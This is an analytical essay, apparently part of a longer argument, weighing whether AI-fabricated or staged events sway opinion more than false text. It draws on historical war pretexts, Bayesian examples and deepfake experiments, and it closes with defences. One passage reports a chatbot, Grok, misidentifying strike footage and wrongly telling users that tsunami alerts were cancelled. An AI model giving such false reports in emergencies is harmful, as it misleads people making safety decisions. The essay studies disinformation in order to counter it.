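Step 4 is the claim that the greater threat is AI that helps someone stage events. It is appealing partly because news of an attack reaches people without anyone asking for their attention. But the claim depends on staged events changing opinions roughly as much as real ones do, and real ones often don't change them. It also depends on the people behind the events keeping the secret for long enough, though in some cases a few days have been enough.

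A fabricated event, unlike a staged one, never happened and exists only as a false record or report. AI can produce a fake film of a burning border post far more easily than it can set fire to one, so it matters whether past harm came from staged or fabricated events.

### Pretexts for war

On 18 September 1931, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria, in north-east China, set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden. They blamed Chinese soldiers, and within months the army had occupied most of the region. Japanese newspapers mostly accepted the army's account. But their readers were already angry, because Chinese soldiers had killed a Japanese officer that summer, and many people hoped that Manchuria would relieve the Depression at home. The government in Tokyo had not approved the operation and tried to contain it, then gave way. By the time a League of Nations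 commission rejected the claim of self-defence a year later, Japan had already set up a puppet state in Manchuria.

On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and left behind the body of a man they had murdered. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Hitler had told his generals on 22 August that he would supply a propaganda reason for the war and that it didn't matter whether anyone found it plausible. Britain and France plainly didn't believe the story, since they declared war on Germany within three days. The invasion didn't depend on whether Germans believed it, and we don't know how many did, because nobody could run an honest poll in Nazi Germany.

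A reported attack that nobody had staged brought the United States openly into the Vietnam War. On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack and fired for three hours at what they took to be enemy boats. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Gulf of Tonkin Resolution*, the captain began to doubt that anyone was there, because the boats kept vanishing from sonar and reappearing elsewhere. A navy pilot overhead saw no sign of them. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that night. Within 72 hours, Congress passed a resolution, by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate, that let him use force across South-East Asia.

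Johnson's advisers had pointed to an intercepted North Vietnamese message that seemed to report the attack, but it turned out to be about the fight on 2 August. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, later reviewed the agency's records and concluded that there had been no second attack. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005) summarises his findings. Most of the intercepts would have shown that nothing had happened, but agency officials gave the country's leaders a skewed selection. Hanyok found no proof of a cover-up. The White House didn't know what the selection left out, though it did know about the captain's doubts.

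The timing of the false report was also convenient for Johnson. His advisers had drafted the resolution months earlier, and he was facing an election and didn't want his opponent, Barry Goldwater, to call him soft on communism. Hanyok, in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, calls the resolution "the carte blanche charter" Johnson "had wanted". Members of Congress were wrong about the attack but seem to have understood what they were voting for. In *Vietnam and the 1964 Election*, Lerner (1995) quotes a senator asking whether the resolution would let the president use force that could lead to war. The resolution's sponsor replied that he would interpret it that way.

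It is less clear how much the incident moved the public. The historian Chris Oppe told The World (2017) that Johnson's approval rose by 30% overnight, but didn't say which poll this came from. Lerner's figures suggest that few Americans were thinking hard about Vietnam. In May 1964, 63% were paying no attention to events there, and in late August, weeks after the air strikes, 30% still had no opinion about what the country should do next. Lerner dates the real rally to 1965, when Johnson sent many more troops and 61% came to support the war. Both accounts could be right, because people can approve of a president for retaliating without learning or deciding much about the war.

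About six weeks after the incident, Johnson received a nearly identical report, but he was sceptical and ordered no retaliation. Oppe doubts that Johnson had learned a lesson and thinks he had already got what he wanted.

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a fifteen-year-old girl known only as Nayirah told a group of American congressmen that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and leave them to die. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story, and Amnesty International endorsed it but later withdrew its support. In 1992 Americans learned that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington and that a public relations firm had helped arrange her appearance. Human rights investigators found no good evidence for the killings she described.

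Several senators had cited the incubator story before the Senate authorised war by 52 votes to 47. The story may have been decisive, since the motion would have failed if three of the 52 had voted the other way. Nobody can tell, because Iraq really had invaded Kuwait and the United Nations had already authorised force, which gave senators other reasons to vote for war. The fabricated event consisted entirely of words, which complicates the claim that events are more persuasive than words.

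On 3 February 2022, American officials announced that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with actors and corpses, as a pretext for invading Ukraine. They released no evidence, and Russia denied the claim. The film they described never appeared, perhaps because the announcement had spoiled the plan, or because Russia had dropped it or never had one. Russia invaded three weeks later anyway.

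### A public to persuade, or leaders who want an excuse

None of these cases shows a staged or false event turning a country against its earlier beliefs. In most of them, people with power already wanted to act, and the event gave them a reason they could state in public. This is much easier than persuasion, because an excuse only has to make opposition embarrassing for a few days and doesn't need to change anyone's beliefs much. A congressman, for example, would have been embarrassed to vote against defending American sailors.

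Secrecy is easier for the same reason. The truth about the Gulf of Tonkin came out over several years, and Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971. By then about 40,000 American servicemen and hundreds of thousands of Vietnamese had died.

But a government set on war can find another excuse or do without one. Germany in 1939 and Russia in 2022 would almost certainly have invaded anyway. The Mukden and Gulf of Tonkin incidents more likely made a difference, because the cabinet in Tokyo and the US Congress, respectively, still had to go along with military action.

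### How suspicion weakens an event as evidence

Suppose a government accuses a neighbouring country of planning a war, and you think there is a 10% chance the accusation is true. Then somebody attacks a border post. You think the chance of an attack like this was 50% if the accusation is true and 0.1% if it is false. The Bayes factor is 500, so your belief in the accusation should rise to 98%.

If there is also a 5% chance that someone would stage an attack to make a false accusation look true, the probability of an attack given a false accusation rises from 0.001 to about 0.051. The Bayes factor falls to about 10, and your belief should rise only to 52%.

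| Chance that someone would stage the attack if the accusation is false | Bayes factor | Belief after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 250 | 97% |
| 1% | 45 | 83% |
| 5% | 10 | 52% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 22% |

Even a slight suspicion of staging makes an attack much weaker evidence for the accusation, because genuine attacks of this kind are so rare when the accusation is false. It also limits how much any attack can raise your belief, however shocking the attack is. With a 5% chance of staging, even an attack that was certain to happen if the accusation is true could raise your belief in the accusation only to 69%.

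So a staged event is most convincing to people who have never considered that someone might stage it. Each exposed case should make the next one less convincing, but it should also make genuine attacks less convincing. If the neighbouring country is planning a war and really did attack the post, a person with a 5% suspicion still ends up at 52%, and anyone who wants to protect the attacker can argue that the suspicion should be higher.

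### Fabricated video against fabricated text

The best-known form of fabricated evidence is the deepfake, a video or recording in which AI makes a person appear to say or do something they never did. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger) tested whether deepfakes deceive people more than older kinds of fake media do.

*Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes an autumn 2020 experiment in which 5,724 Americans saw a news feed that looked like Facebook. For some people, the feed included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Others saw a real attack advert instead, or neither. The video deceived 42% of the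 people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video made people feel worse about Warren, but not significantly more than the other fakes or the advert did.

These deepfakes were from 2020, and today's look much better. But more realistic ones may not change the result much, because people who read the text version believed it just as often.

The participants then tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Only 21% spotted a fake Hillary Clinton making a dull point about tax, while 89% spotted a fake Donald Trump announcing his resignation before the election. Two clips can't establish a rule, and anyone would have heard about a real resignation. But the pattern fits the suspicion calculation's prediction, and it is a problem for fabricators, because evidence has to be improbable to change a belief a great deal, and people suspect improbable clips of being fake.

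### Influence that survives a warning

A clip that viewers know is fake has a Bayes factor of 1, so it should not change their beliefs. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, that tested whether people ignore such clips.

In the first two experiments, participants watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants watched a deepfake, and others watched an ordinary film of an actor reading the same script. Before watching, they saw a general warning that deepfakes exist, a specific warning that this video was a deepfake, or no warning. The table shows the share of participants in the second and third experiments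 who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Official, real film | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Influencer, real film | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

When slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words, only 10% judged the official guilty based on the video. A specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Some of the remaining influence came from participants who didn't believe the warning. But among participants in the first experiment who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, 54% still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty.

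The result may overstate the problem. John Carter doesn't exist, so the question about his guilt makes sense only within a story, and participants knew little of that story beyond the video. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that this could have affected the answers. A voter who sees a fake video of a real politician can weigh it against years of other information.

A larger experiment had a similar result. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, had 1,250 British adults read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed to have recognised a local politician at the wheel. A warning reduced the video's effect, but people who saw the warning and the video still thought the politician guiltier than people who saw no video did. The researchers had expected participants to trust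 the woman less when she spoke with an Indian accent, but participants trusted her slightly more, possibly because flaws in an AI voice are harder to notice in an unfamiliar accent.

People seem to remember the warnings. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports that participants accurately remembered which statements had come from labelled deepfakes, though those who approved of the speaker, Joe Biden, were somewhat less accurate. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) reports that fact-checks also help. However, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which fact-checks did not fully repair a politician's reputation.

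### Real evidence dismissed as fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a guilty person gains when the public knows that fakes exist. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 Americans.

Participants saw a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some read it as text and others watched the video. Then, in four of the experiments, the politician either said nothing or falsely claimed that the report was misinformation. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

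Falsely calling a text report fake raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations when the claim stressed uncertainty and 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed a politician who had stayed silent, but only 32% to 34% opposed one who had called the report fake. Even supporters of the other party became more favourable. Support was also higher after a false claim than after an apology.

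Politicians who falsely called a real scandal fake mostly failed to gain support when the evidence was on video. Only one of the four tests with video produced a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents. That test took place in November 2022, while the earlier one, in February 2021, found no gain. Over the same period, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. It is unclear whether this explains the difference, since the later test also followed an election. But if people trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake, video probably offers a good deal less protection against false denials now.

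False denials could raise support for the politician even when people didn't believe them. In the fifth experiment, which asked most clearly about belief, 44% of people thought the politician had really made the remark if the politician stayed silent, compared with 35% or 36% after a false denial. The earlier experiments mostly found no clear change in belief, yet support still rose. Perhaps some people just wanted a reason to forgive the politician, much as Johnson wanted a reason to bomb North Vietnam. The false claims had no detectable effect on trust in the media, although trust was already low.

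Barari and colleagues found that party loyalty affects judgements of real footage more than judgements of fakes. They used a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting to Russia's president that he would have more flexibility after the election. Half of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats thought it was authentic.

### Fakes in recent crises

In May 2025, India and Pakistan came close to full-scale war. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, reports that AI-made satellite images and invented footage of strikes flooded social media, along with a fake recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. Stockwell (2026), a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, reports in *Riot Starter* that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, misidentified old footage from an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike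 on a Pakistani airbase.

During that year's conflict between Israel and Iran, both sides also circulated AI-made videos of missile strikes. In July, after a powerful earthquake off Russia, fake tsunami videos drew millions of views while people around the Pacific were trying to find out whether to leave the coast. Grok also wrongly told users that the authorities had cancelled the alerts.

Late in 2025, after terrorists attacked Bondi Beach in Australia, a pro-Kremlin network shared an AI-generated image that appeared to show a survivor faking his injuries. Stockwell reports that the image got more than 10 million views on social media and fed a conspiracy theory that Israel had arranged the attack. Fabricating evidence that a real event was staged is much easier than staging an event, and it exploits the same suspicion that protects people from actual deception.

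These counts measure exposure and don't show whether people believed the clips. Nobody seems to have polled Indians or Pakistanis before and after the fake nuclear alert, and people sometimes share a clip to mock it. In March 2022, a fake video appeared to show Ukraine's president telling Ukrainians to surrender, but it was so poorly made that it probably fooled few people. Still, people may see a widely shared clip more than once, and NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* reports that seeing the same deepfake again raises belief in it.

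The clearest harm came from a false text. In 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England, and a website that used AI to repackage news published false information about his identity. Extremist groups used the rumours to organise anti-Muslim protests, and days of riots followed. Stockwell cites a parliamentary inquiry that blamed the lack of official information about the suspect for allowing the rumours to spread. Because the murders were real, the fabricators had to supply only an explanation. People were already frightened and angry, and some of the rioters must have been hostile to migrants before they read anything about the suspect.

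### Where AI makes the danger greater

AI has made false photographs, recordings and documents very cheap to produce. It has done much the same for false witnesses, as the woman in the hit-and-run experiment shows. It can also help create the appearance of a crowd. According to Stockwell, after a driver hit people at Liverpool football club's victory parade in 2025, 40% of the speculation that he was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts. The accounts' owners seem to have wanted advertising money more than unrest.

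Staging a physical event is still hard because it takes people, equipment and a place, and anyone involved may later talk. Commercial satellites and bystanders with phones now record much that nobody would have seen in 1931. AI can add false recordings, but it can't remove the real ones or make hundreds of local people remember an explosion that didn't happen. So there is little evidence for the version of step 4 in which AI helps stage real events, and considerably more for the version in which it fabricates records of events.

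Even that version doesn't support ranking events above text. In the experiment with Warren, a fake video deceived people no more often than a paragraph did. A fabricated event also needs somebody to explain what it means, and a chatbot can do that. Most political AI video isn't an attempt to deceive, either. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive deepfakes are only a fraction of the total.

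Fabricated events are most dangerous when a few people have to decide before anyone can check whether the events are real. Wagman, in *Weaponized AI*, worries that a fake of a head of state making threats could bring countries to the brink of war before experts had examined it. This hasn't happened, but Wagman mentions a smaller case in which an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The fraud only had to convince that employee, and the company discovered it after the transfer.

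Presidents and generals are better protected than that employee. They have radar, spies and telephone lines to the other side, which a viral clip can't alter. But Johnson had most of these too, and his own intelligence agency supplied the misleading evidence. He announced the air strikes on television the same night the report arrived. The next day, neither destroyer found any wreckage, according to another Council on Foreign Relations essay. Waiting a day would have given him another reason to doubt the attack, though he might have ignored that one too.

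### Defences

Provenance records are digital signatures that a camera or editing program attaches to an image to show when someone took, edited or generated it. They can help an honest photographer rebut a politician who calls a genuine picture fake. But few social networks display them, and as long as most genuine pictures lack a signature, a missing one is only weak evidence of fakery. If a tenth of genuine photographs carried a signature and no fakes did, a missing signature would lower the odds that a photograph is genuine by only a tenth (a Bayes factor of 0.9). Signatures also can't reveal staging, because a photograph of a staged attack can carry a valid signature.

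Independent witnesses help against both staging and fabrication. In the border post example, the suspicion of staging was 5% and belief after the attack was 52%. If inspectors from a neutral country would confirm 90% of genuine attacks but also mistakenly confirm 10% of staged ones, their confirmation should raise belief to about 90%, and a failure to confirm should lower it to about 11%. No other defence does as much both to expose a false event and to restore belief in a real one. However, inspectors take time to arrive, and at Mukden the League's commission took months.

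Early disclosure, which the United States tried in February 2022, works by raising suspicion before the event happens. If listeners' suspicion of staging rises from 0.1% to 20%, the attack on the border post takes their belief to 22% instead of 97%. The disclosing government has to be credible, but it may have to withhold its proof to protect its sources. Disclosure also gives the other side a ready excuse if a genuine attack follows, though a specific prediction does less harm in this way than a vague one. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings about deepfakes because theirs made people trust a real film less without making them better at recognising a fake one.

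Delaying a response requires no new invention and can defeat a deception that only has to hold for three days. Beaty suggests that social media platforms slow the spread of unverified posts during emergencies, since engagement with a viral post can halve in under two hours, before most fact-checkers have finished. Governments could similarly agree not to retaliate for an isolated incident until someone outside the chain of command has examined the evidence. A reprisal for shots that missed can usually wait that long, but a tsunami warning or the response to a real bombardment can't.
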